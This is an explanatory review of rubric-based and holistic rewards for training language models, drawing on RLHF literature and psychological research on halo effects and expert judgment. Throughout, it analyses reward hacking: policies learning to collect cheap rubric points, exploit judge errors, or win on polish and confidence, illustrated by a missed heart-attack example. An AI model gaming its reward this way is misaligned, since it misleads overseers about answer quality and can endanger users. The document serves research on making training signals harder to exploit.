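# Criterion-level rubrics and fine-grained feedback as a defense against exploitation of holistic raters

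## Holistic ratings, criterion-level ratings and what can go wrong with each

Developers train language models partly on ratings. A person or another language model scores the model's answers, and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. A rating is holistic when the rater gives a whole answer one overall score or picks the better of two answers. Holistic ratings are quick to collect and do not require anyone to define a good answer beforehand. However, confidence, length and polish can sway the rater, and a model trained on these ratings learns to supply those qualities whether or not its answers improve.

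Criterion-level rubrics and fine-grained feedback are meant to make raters harder to exploit. The rater answers several narrow questions about a response, or marks particular errors where they occur, and a formula turns the results into a reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, read the technical reports on the Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 models as signs that developers increasingly build rubric-like criteria into production training, though the companies document the practice only in part. However, splitting the judgment may only move the weakness elsewhere instead of removing it.

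### From ratings to a training signal

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Third, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

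When the ratings are comparisons, the reward model usually learns from a simple statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $r$ so that the answers people preferred come out as probable winners. The data contain which answer won and nothing about why. If the better-informed answers in the collection also happen to be the longer ones, the reward model has no direct way to tell which of the two properties the raters cared about.

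Developers can also skip the reward model and have a general-purpose language model, called a judge, score the answers directly. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while model ratings have little noise but more bias. Bias is probably worse for training, because noise tends to cancel over many thousands of answers, whereas a steady preference for some irrelevant feature is the sort of regularity an optimizer finds.

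Whatever produces it, the score is a proxy reward: the measurable quantity that training raises in place of the quality people want. Reward hacking is what happens when the proxy reward goes up while the intended quality stalls or falls. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward can score well on new prompts too, because the score itself is measuring the wrong thing. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, covers the case: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

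$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty limits how hard the policy can push on a flawed score. It does nothing to repair the score.

Suppose a man writes that his 61-year-old father is sweating and has had an ache in his jaw and left arm since the morning. He asks what his father can take for the pain. Answer A has headings and bullet points. It attributes the ache to a muscle strain, explains how to take a common painkiller, says to check for allergies and other medicines first, suggests a warm compress, lists further symptoms to watch for, and advises seeing his regular doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. Answer B says in two sentences that this may be a heart attack, and that the man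 should call an ambulance now and not let his father drive himself.

B is the right answer, and A could lead to the father's death. A rater with no medical training and only a few minutes might still give A an 8 out of 10 and B a 5, because A looks thorough and answers the question the son asked. The reward model is then trained on one more example in which calm, tidy, complete-looking text scores higher, and the policy learns to write more of it. Nobody intended to reward a missed heart attack, and nobody could tell from the 8 alone that this had happened.

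### Criteria, span labels and checklists

There are three common ways to split the single judgment. The most general is the rubric, a set of criteria, usually weighted. The rater judges the answer on each criterion separately. A rubric can apply to every prompt or to only one. Lambert reprints one written for a prompt asking for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are "hard rules", such as including exactly five artifacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The other five are looser "principles", such as avoiding irrelevant detail.

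Writing such lists by hand for thousands of prompts is expensive, so language models often do it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, using a reference answer as a stand-in for an expert. They wanted the criteria to be based on expert knowledge, cover many aspects of quality, including common mistakes, and be weighted by importance. They also wanted each criterion to be self-contained, so that a rater could judge it without looking anything up.

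Span labels attach a judgment to a place in the text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines a label as a triple $\langle c, b, e \rangle$, where $c$ is the category of error and $b$ and $e$ are the positions in the answer where the error begins and ends. For long answers to factual questions, it uses three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. Each category has its own reward model. The one for facts gives a reward after every sentence and the one for relevance after every part of a sentence, whereas a holistic reward model gives one score at the end of the answer. In the invented case, a medically trained rater would mark A's sentence about muscle strain as incorrect, and the penalty would apply to that sentence. The missing mention of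 an ambulance is harder to mark because an omission has no location. The missing-information label therefore applies only to whole answers, so even this finest-grained scheme includes one judgment of the whole answer.

A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes-or-no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) adds a strict condition: an answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every item. Each item should cover a single aspect of quality and be objective enough that a short computer program can sometimes check it ("Does the text contain 3 commas?"). However, the paper's reward is a weighted average of the item scores. Much of the trouble with using rubrics as rewards arises because an answer that fails one item, and is therefore unacceptable by the definition, loses only that item's share of the reward.

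### The weighted sum

The standard rubric reward, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable. Faults to avoid can enter the sum as positively worded criteria ("avoids misinformation"), or as negative weights with some adjustment to keep the range.

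A plausible rubric for the father's case, also invented, might run as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Names a possible cause of the pain | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists further symptoms to watch for | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Says to check allergies and current medicines | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives advice on easing the discomfort | 2 | 1 | 0 |
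| Suggests a follow-up with the regular doctor | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 14. Answer A earns 9 points, so $R_A = 9/14 \approx 0.64$. Answer B earns $5 + 2 = 7$, so $R_B = 7/14 = 0.50$. Answer A, the dangerous one, still scores higher, but the table now shows the problem, which is its zero on the criterion with the largest weight.

That visibility is a large part of the case for decomposition. When one rater gives an answer 8 and another gives it 5, nobody can tell from the scores what they disagree about. If they fill in the table instead, the disagreement can be traced to a particular row and settled by rereading the answer or rewording the criterion. Shan and Shao list this interpretability among the main motives for rubrics, along with control. For example, a developer who wants more caution about medicines can raise one weight without changing the others.

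The narrower questions should also be easier to answer correctly. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* points out that a judge giving an overall grade must first decide which aspects of the answer to consider. A specific yes-or-no question removes that decision. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that people find it hard to say which of two answers is better overall when each has a different mix of faults. A judge needs no medical training to check "Does the answer tell the user to call an ambulance now?", because the person who wrote the question has already applied the medical knowledge.

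Proponents also expect rubrics to keep superficial features from raising scores. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. In the table above, A's headings and bullet points don't raise its score because no row rewards them. But rubrics often do include rows for style, which weakens this argument. The museum rubric has one for engaging language and another for consistent format. Even without such rows, a rater's overall impression can influence the scores on unrelated criteria, which psychologists call the halo effect.

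### Three places where the scheme can fail

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric scores are still proxy rewards, because the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which need not mean giving good answers. They distinguish errors in the judging from gaps in the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds a weakness in the step that combines the judge's verdicts.

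A judge can score a criterion wrongly. Answer A ends with advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. A careless judge may accept this for the ambulance row, since both concern getting medical help, and raise A's reward from 0.64 to 1.00. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependency on the quality of the judge as an inherent drawback of using rubrics. The direction of the error also matters, because a judge that wrongly grants credit rewards bad behaviour, which the policy will then repeat, while one that wrongly refuses credit withholds some reward from good behaviour. To isolate judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues have stronger judges score the same answers against the same criteria with the same weights, so any difference in reward must come from the judging.

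Even perfect judging would not make up for a missing criterion. Answer A tells a family that a possible heart attack is a muscle strain, and the table has no criterion against false reassurance. The row about causes even gives the answer credit, because a muscle strain is a possible cause of an aching arm. Shan and Shao describe the general pattern, in which an answer satisfies the wording of a criterion but violates its purpose. Their example is a model that declares it has ensured safety without doing any of the work.

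All six criteria in the table are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. An answer meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or a page of padding. Rubrics are likely to lean toward presence because it is easier to list what a good answer should include than to foresee every way of spoiling it. Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph can raise the score but cannot lower it. The natural check is rubric-free evaluation, in which a capable rater or judge sees the answers without any criteria and decides which is better. If one answer scores higher on the rubric but the rubric-free judge prefers the other, the rubric may have missed something that matters.

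Combining the verdicts can also rank the worse response first. Every verdict in the table is correct and the most important criterion has the largest weight, yet A beats B. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that a gain on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. B would win only if the ambulance weight were raised above 7, and each additional minor criterion that A meets and B does not would raise that threshold. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues chose, 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. A rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints defines essential criteria as those whose omission invalidates the response, but a weighted sum only lowers the response's score for the omission.

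Training makes this worse than a scoring quirk. If $p_k$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $k$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_k w_k p_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

so an increase in $p_k$ pays at the fixed rate $w_k / \sum_k w_k$, however hard the criterion is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* draws the consequence for medical advice. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not reliably have, while a reminder to drink water comes almost free, and a policy that maximizes expected reward will collect the cheap points first. Many rubric experiments use a training algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If A and B were the only two in the group, the update would make answers like A more likely and answers like B less so. Non-compensatory rules, such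 as a gate that sets the reward to zero when a critical criterion fails, are the obvious alternative.

The last two failures are easy to confuse. If a judge prefers B to A without using the rubric, something is wrong with the rubric's verdict, but the cause could be a missing criterion or a bad trade-off between the existing ones. Telling these apart requires an experiment that keeps the wording of every criterion fixed and changes only the rule for combining them. The difference matters because neither a stronger judge nor a more careful rewording of the ambulance row would change A's score of 0.64.

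## Halo effects when people rate several traits separately

The case for separate criteria assumes that a rater can judge one criterion without being influenced by the others or by a general impression. Psychologists have tested this assumption for about a century. In most of their experiments, people rate other people, such as officers, lecturers or job candidates, so the results apply to written answers only by analogy, though research on essay scoring is more directly relevant.

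### Officers and lecturers

Walter Dill Scott devised a rating plan for the army on which superiors scored officers separately for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. The instructions firmly told them to estimate each quality independently. Thorndike (1920) examined the results and concluded that the raters had not done so. When one rater scored 137 aviation cadets, his ratings of intelligence correlated at .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one.) Three more raters produced weaker correlations, between .28 and .39. Thorndike thought the figures were too high, and too similar to one another, to describe the men accurately. Even ratings of flying, a specialized skill, correlated at .67 on average with ratings of general ability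 as an officer when eight raters scored both. He attributed this to raters thinking of a man as rather good or rather inferior and letting that feeling colour every particular judgment, like a halo.

However, the qualities may really have gone together; perhaps the fitter cadets were also the better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) add another possibility in *The Halo Effect*. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both raters will give correlated scores for likability and looks, although neither judgment has influenced the other. Correlations alone therefore can't show that a halo exists. To show one, an experimenter has to change the overall impression while keeping the particular attributes the same.

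Nisbett and Wilson filmed a Belgian lecturer with a strong accent in two interviews of about seven minutes, answering the same questions in English. In one he was warm and said that he encouraged discussion. In the other he was cold and said that he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't otherwise be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, along with his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent, on eight-point scales. Liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. A large majority of students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while a large majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but nearly everyone in the cold group found it irritating.

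The instructor might have smiled more in the warm version. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms about the same in each. So the difference in the original ratings of those two traits was probably caused by what he said. The silent tapes can't show whether his accent also differed, and he may have softened it in the warm version.

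The students did not notice this effect. Most of those asked whether liking the lecturer had influenced their other ratings said it had not. Another group were asked whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, which is close to the opposite of what happened. In conversations afterwards, most students still denied the influence, some of them heatedly. This casts doubt on any quality check that asks raters whether an answer's style affected their scores.

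Nisbett and Wilson also separate a weak form of halo from a strong one. In the weak form, people use their general impression to fill in what they don't know. A rater who has no time to look up a drug dose may assume that a well-written answer gives the correct one. In the strong form, the impression changes how people judge something they can observe directly, as it did with the lecturer's face. Giving raters more time or knowledge should help with the weak form, but it is less clear that it would help with the strong one.

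Halo effects also occur when people grade text. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it. The effect was especially large when the essay was poor. The graders had the whole essay in front of them, so they did not need to guess at its quality.

### What averaging does to a shared error

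A small model shows why halo is a bigger problem for a rubric than ordinary carelessness. Let the score on criterion $k$ be

$$s_k = t_k + h + e_k,$$

where $t_k$ is the score the answer deserves and $e_k$ is an accidental error, unrelated to the errors on the other criteria. The halo $h$ is the same on every criterion because it comes from the rater's impression of the whole answer. Averaging over $K$ criteria gives

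$$\bar{s} = \bar{t} + h + \bar{e}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where SD is the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, and $\sigma_e$ is its value on one criterion.

Suppose a rater scores five criteria, with a typical random error of 1 point on each and a halo effect that shifts every score by 0.5 points. Averaging the scores reduces the random error to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ points but leaves the halo at 0.5 points, so the halo becomes the larger error. Changing the weights doesn't help, since a halo of $h$ on every criterion shifts the weighted average by $\sum_k w_k h / \sum_k w_k = h$.

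Suppose two answers are equally good, but one looks more polished and gains 0.5 points on every criterion as a result. If the accidental errors are normally distributed, the polished answer wins about 64% of the time with one criterion, 79% with five and 94% with twenty. Adding criteria makes this undeserved win more likely. In this respect, halo resembles the steady biases that Lambert attributes to model ratings.

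A halo that adds half a point to every answer is harmless. It changes no ranking, and training algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt would subtract it along with the group's average. Halo does damage when $h$ differs between answers because of something like formatting. Even then, it cancels when two criteria are compared within one answer, because $s_j - s_k$ contains no $h$. A developer can therefore learn from a rubric that an answer is weaker on accuracy than on clarity, even if its total is too high. But the policy is rewarded on the total, which still includes the halo.

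Averaging ratings from several raters reduces part of the halo effect. According to *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), Rugg studied army ratings in the early 1920s and concluded that averaging several judgments was more accurate than relying on one rater, whose general attitude toward the person got in the way. In the model, $h$ can be split into a part $c$ that all raters share and a part $u$ peculiar to each. Averaging over $m$ raters reduces the typical size of the $u$ part to $\sigma_u/\sqrt{m}$ but leaves $c$ unchanged. It therefore reduces the effect of one rater's fondness for a turn of phrase, which is part of $u$, but not the effect of a confident tone that impresses nearly everybody, which is part of $c$ and is also the kind of feature that a policy can learn to produce.

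### True and illusory halo

It is hard to pick the rating method with the least halo because researchers have measured halo in different ways. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three journals between 1975 and 1977 and found four different measures. Some researchers looked at the correlations between scores on different traits, and others at how few underlying factors could account for those correlations. Others measured the spread of one rater's scores for one person and counted a narrow spread as halo. The fourth measure was a statistical test of whether particular raters favoured particular people across traits.

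All of these can mislead for the reason that Nisbett and Wilson gave. A perfect rater will produce a narrow spread when scoring an officer who is good at everything, and high correlations when scoring many such officers together with some who are bad at everything. Psychologists call the correlation that exists in the people or things rated true halo, and what the rater adds illusory halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argue that existing research had not managed to separate the two. For most of the century, the dominant view in the field was that halo is common, that raters cause it by letting a general evaluation influence specific judgments, that it inflates correlations and that it does harm. They consider every major element of this view wrong or problematic, and call for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.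 On their view, a training course or rating form should not get credit merely because the scores it produces correlate less.

The model makes the objection easier to see. If $h$ is unrelated to the true scores, the correlation between the scores on two criteria is

$$\mathrm{corr}(s_j, s_k) = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_h^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the true correlation and each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the square of a typical size. Let the true scores vary by 1 point, the halo by 0.5 and the accidental error by 1. If the true correlation is 0, the observed one is about .11, so halo has inflated it. If the true correlation is .5, the observed one is only .33, because the accidental error has pulled the correlation down further than the halo pushed it up. An investigator who knew the truth and compared the two figures would conclude that this rater had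 less than no halo.

Such results do occur and are called "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyses two earlier datasets and supports the same explanation, that real halo can be present even when ratings are too inaccurate to show it. One dataset came from *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (Murphy and Reynolds, 1988), in which people watched sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo, meaning how strongly the performers' qualities were actually correlated. Only extreme differences in true halo produced reliable differences in the ratings, and raters overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. With the numbers above, the model similarly gives an observed correlation higher than the true one only when the true one is below .2.

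The formula also implies that a halo index can improve while the ratings get worse. If the true correlation stays at .5 and the accidental error grows from 1 point to 1.5, the observed correlation drops from .33 to about .21. The index would register this drop as less halo, even though the halo hasn't changed.

Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found that the size of the rater's error was unrelated to the size of the true correlation, which fits the idea that $h$ is a general impression added to the real differences. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, asked whether some people are prone to halo. In their laboratory study, a rater's halo errors were moderately stable when the rater saw the same people in the same performances. The average stability coefficient was only .20 when the behaviour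 changed, and .18 when both the people and their behaviour changed. Dismissing the raters with the worst halo scores would probably achieve little, because the error depends heavily on what they were rating.

Halo may even be useful at times. Following a suggestion by Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, Goffin, Jelley and Wagner (2003) tested the effect of inducing it deliberately in *Is halo helpful?*. If a rater's overall impression is well founded and the separate scores are noisy, pulling each score toward that impression could make the scores more accurate. But training a policy to make a good impression would make the rater's overall impression less reliable.

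The moratorium weakens much of the research on remedies, which usually used a halo index as the outcome measure. It does not affect experiments like the one with the Belgian lecturer, which do not need correlations between traits.

### Instructions, scales and training

Telling raters to keep the criteria apart is the easiest remedy, but it has a poor record. Thorndike's raters had such instructions and still showed halo. *The Effects of Halo Reduction Training on Individuals Varying in Cognitive Complexity* (Dandage, 1978) reviews the later research and cites a 1974 study by Follman and colleagues in which telling raters to consider each item independently did not significantly reduce halo.

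Another old idea for reducing halo is to have raters score everyone on one trait before going on to the next. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, recommends this. Dandage describes a 1956 test by Johnson and Vidulich in which some raters scored all the people on one trait per day, and others scored one person per day on all the traits. The first group's ratings showed significantly less halo. Since the people and traits were the same in both conditions, a true correlation between the traits can't explain the difference. However, Dandage lists five studies that did not confirm the finding: Taylor and Hastman (1956), Johnson (1963), Blumberg, De Soto and Kuethe (1966), Brown (1968) and Fontaine (1977). Blumberg and colleagues, for example, found no difference between rating each name on seven traits before moving to the next name and rating all the names on one trait at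 a time. Perhaps the full day between traits gave Johnson and Vidulich's raters time to forget their impressions, but a comparison across separate studies can't establish that. Reordering the work takes little extra effort, so it may still be worth doing, but it can't be relied on to reduce halo.

Rewriting the scale seems more promising, and is closest to what rubric authors do. A behaviourally anchored scale describes the conduct that belongs to each score, so that a 2 for punctuality might read "arrives late about once a week". Dandage's review contains both favourable and unfavourable results for such scales. Keaveny and McGann (1975) found that students rating their professors showed less halo with anchored scales than with plain graphic ones. Burnaska and Hollman (1974), however, found no advantage in halo for anchored scales over the same scales without anchors, or over scales whose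 dimensions the researchers had chosen in advance. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* sums up many such comparisons by calling scale modification not a particularly useful strategy. Heneman, who measured accuracy, unexpectedly found that raters were more accurate about traits than about behaviours, and suggested that people store what they see of others in terms of traits. That conclusion was tentative, but these results should still lower confidence that concrete wording alone will keep a general impression out of the scores.

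Training has worked better, at least on the usual measures. In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975), Latham, Wexley and Pursell randomly assigned 60 managers to a workshop, a group discussion or no training. In the workshop, managers watched videotaped candidates, rated them, compared their ratings and discussed how to avoid the errors they had made. The discussion group defined the same errors, thought of examples from their own experience and worked out solutions.

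Six months later, Latham and colleagues tested everyone with a method that avoids the trouble with correlations. Each manager read a folder about a job candidate, including references and work experience but nothing about education. The folder was highly favourable for half of the managers and extremely unfavourable for the other half. All of them then watched the same videotape of the candidate answering questions about her education, and rated her educational qualifications from 1 to 9. Untrained managers gave an average of 8.4 after the favourable folder and 6.8 after the unfavourable one. The averages were 8.5 and 8.1 in the workshop group and 8.4 and 8.2 in the discussion group, and neither difference was significant. Each group had only ten managers per version of the folder, so the test could easily have missed a small remaining halo. The test exercises also resembled the training.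 But the result lasted half a year, and the managers couldn't have produced it merely by spreading their scores.

That last point matters because other training studies are open to the same doubt. Dandage trained half of a group of 40 undergraduates with a lecture and discussion and found significantly less halo in their ratings, measured as a wider spread of scores across traits. But a student who has just heard that good raters give varied scores can widen the spread without judging the traits any better. In *Effects of Rater Training: Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy* (1980), Bernardin and Pence reported that training could reduce both halo and accuracy. A response set is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, and their raters had apparently learned that low and uneven scores look like good rating. In the model, such training adds to $e_k$ and leaves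 $h$ unchanged. Developers who train annotators should therefore test them on answers whose correct scores are known.

A more recent approach is to put people in an analytical frame of mind before they start rating. In two of the experiments in *Reducing the Halo Effect by Stimulating Analytic Thinking*, participants first worked on Raven's matrices, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, or did a writing task. An irrelevant central trait then biased them less than it biased the control group. This is evidence that the halo effect depends partly on how much thought a rater gives to the task. The improvement may not last through a working day of several hundred ratings.

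### A separate rater for each trait

The most drastic remedy is to have each rater score only one trait. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, tested this on 2,000 student essays written for a seventh-grade prompt. In education, analytic scoring means giving an essay a separate score on each of several traits, in this case the development of ideas, organization, voice, and conventions such as grammar and spelling. Four groups of raters each scored one trait, and a fifth group scored all four. Two randomly chosen raters from each group read each essay, and the researchers added the pair's scores together.

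| Pair of traits | Correlation with separate raters | Correlation with one group scoring all four |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

All six correlations between traits were .12 to .17 higher when the same people scored every trait. The essays were identical, so true halo was the same in both conditions. Lower noise cannot explain the rise either, because raters who scored all four traits agreed with each other less on every trait (correlations of .39 to .49, against .47 to .55 for the specialists), and extra noise should have lowered the correlations between traits. However, Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in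 age, although they reached similar rates of agreement in training.

Most of the correlation remained even with separate raters, however. After correcting for measurement error, Lai and colleagues concluded that the scores distinguished at best two things, conventions and a general writing ability that included the other three traits, and even these correlated at .85. Voice and organization had an estimated correlation of .99, so a rubric that scored them separately would mostly count one quality twice.

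Conventions contributed least to the halo among raters who scored every trait, and organization contributed most. This gives some support to narrow criteria, since judging spelling leaves less room for interpretation than judging structure. But the training had encouraged raters to score conventions last, and Lai and colleagues point out that the order of scoring might explain the pattern.

Their statistical model also produced a result they found odd. It included a factor for whatever the specialist raters' scores had in common beyond the four traits. If using separate raters had removed the halo, this factor's variance should have been small. It was about twice that of any single trait, and the factor correlated at .91 with the matching factor for raters who scored everything. Some of this may be real quality that the four traits failed to capture. It could also be a shared reaction to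 something like fluency, which would affect the score on every trait even though a different person rated each one. In the earlier notation, giving each criterion its own rater averages out $u$ but leaves $c$ in the reward.

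## Structured and intuitive judgment compared in expert decisions

The halo experiments tested whether people can keep several judgments apart. Research on expert decisions tests whether keeping them apart improves decisions, which it can check against later outcomes such as how long a patient lives or how well an employee does the job.

Researchers often merge two questions: whether an expert should judge the parts of a case separately, and whether the expert or a formula should combine those judgments into a decision. A rubric reward both separates the judgments and combines them with a formula, so if it works better than a holistic rating, the comparison alone can't show which change helped.

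| Arrangement | Who judges the parts | Who combines them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgment | Nobody, at least explicitly | The expert | A casual job interview |
| Separate judgments, then an overall one | The expert | The expert | A doctor codes the features of a biopsy, then rates its severity |
| Separate judgments, then a formula | The expert | A formula | A rubric reward |

### Formulas against experts

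In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by trained clinicians with predictions made by combining information in a formula. The formula was at least as accurate in every study.

Grove and Meehl (1996) define two methods of prediction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method relies on informal contemplation and sometimes on discussion with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses an explicit procedure, such as an equation. The full meta-analysis of 136 studies, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the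 analysis. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. So neither method had a clear advantage in roughly half of the studies or more.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies to compare formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information used in the formula, and in many cases they had more. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome.

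| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Combining applicants' results with a formula gives a correlation with job performance more than 50% higher than letting experts combine them. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants can lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by leaving this step to experts.

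Part of the formula's lead may be an artefact, because a regression that fits its weights to one sample also fits that sample's chance patterns, and the weights then work less well on the next group of applicants. With the strictest correction for this, the lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not do better than the formula on either. On the other hand, the near tie in the last row depends on one sample of 38 students, for whom faculty ratings correlated at .74 with academic achievement and the formula at .54. This is the only one of the 25 samples in which the experts did better. Without it, their average in that row would be about .38.

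Why do experts lose to a formula when they have the same facts? Kuncel and colleagues use the lens model, a theory by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which a person predicts an outcome from a set of cues, such as test scores and interview answers. Its standard equation is

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcome, and $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear formula's predictions from the same cues. $R_s$ measures how consistently experts apply their usual weights, and $G$ measures how closely those weights reproduce the best formula's predictions. $C$ captures any real insight beyond a weighted sum of the cues, and researchers typically find that it is zero or very small.

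If $C$ is zero, only the first term remains. Suppose the best formula's predictions correlate with the outcome at .50, and the expert has fairly good weights ($G = .8$) but applies them unevenly ($R_s = .75$). The expert's judgments will then correlate with the outcome at $.8 \times .5 \times .75 = .30$. A formula that applied the expert's weights the same way every time would reach $.8 \times .5 = .40$.

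Psychologists call replacing experts with models of their judgments bootstrapping, and the model is usually more accurate than the expert. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that Goldberg built linear models of 29 clinical psychologists who were diagnosing patients from personality tests, and 26 of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The one published exception that Dawes knew of concerned 43 loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and the models of them 72%. But several of the financial ratios used for the predictions had very skewed distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the new models were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

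A formula that improves single decisions by removing inconsistency (raising $R_s$ to 1) may improve a training signal by less, because inconsistency is noise, which does less harm in training than bias. Correcting bad weights should matter more. Kuncel and colleagues think experts pay too much attention to salient cues. They suggest that a candidate's demeanour may influence assessors even when it is unrelated to later performance, which is the same kind of error as rewarding a confident tone.

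### Equal weights

The formula doesn't need especially good weights either. Dawes calls a linear model improper if its weights are not optimal, for instance because someone guessed them or made them all equal. He tested such a model on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom faculty had rated from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The model's three predictors were the student's score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college.

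A regression that took its weights from half of the students correlated at .38 with the faculty ratings when Dawes checked it on new data. Weighting the predictors equally gave .48. The admissions committee's average rating, made when the students applied, correlated at only .19. The .19 is unreliable because the committee's rating scale kept changing and Dawes could use only 23 students. The committee had also selected all of them, so the data exclude the applicants it thought poorly of. This range restriction lowers the correlation because the remaining ratings are too similar to distinguish people well.

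Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitting needs a lot of data. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better on a new sample. A rubric with ten criteria would therefore need 150 to 200 answers of known quality, which a developer who writes a new rubric for every prompt will not have. Simple weights also did well against expert judgment. In eight of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, the formula was an unweighted sum or average, and it beat the experts in all eight.

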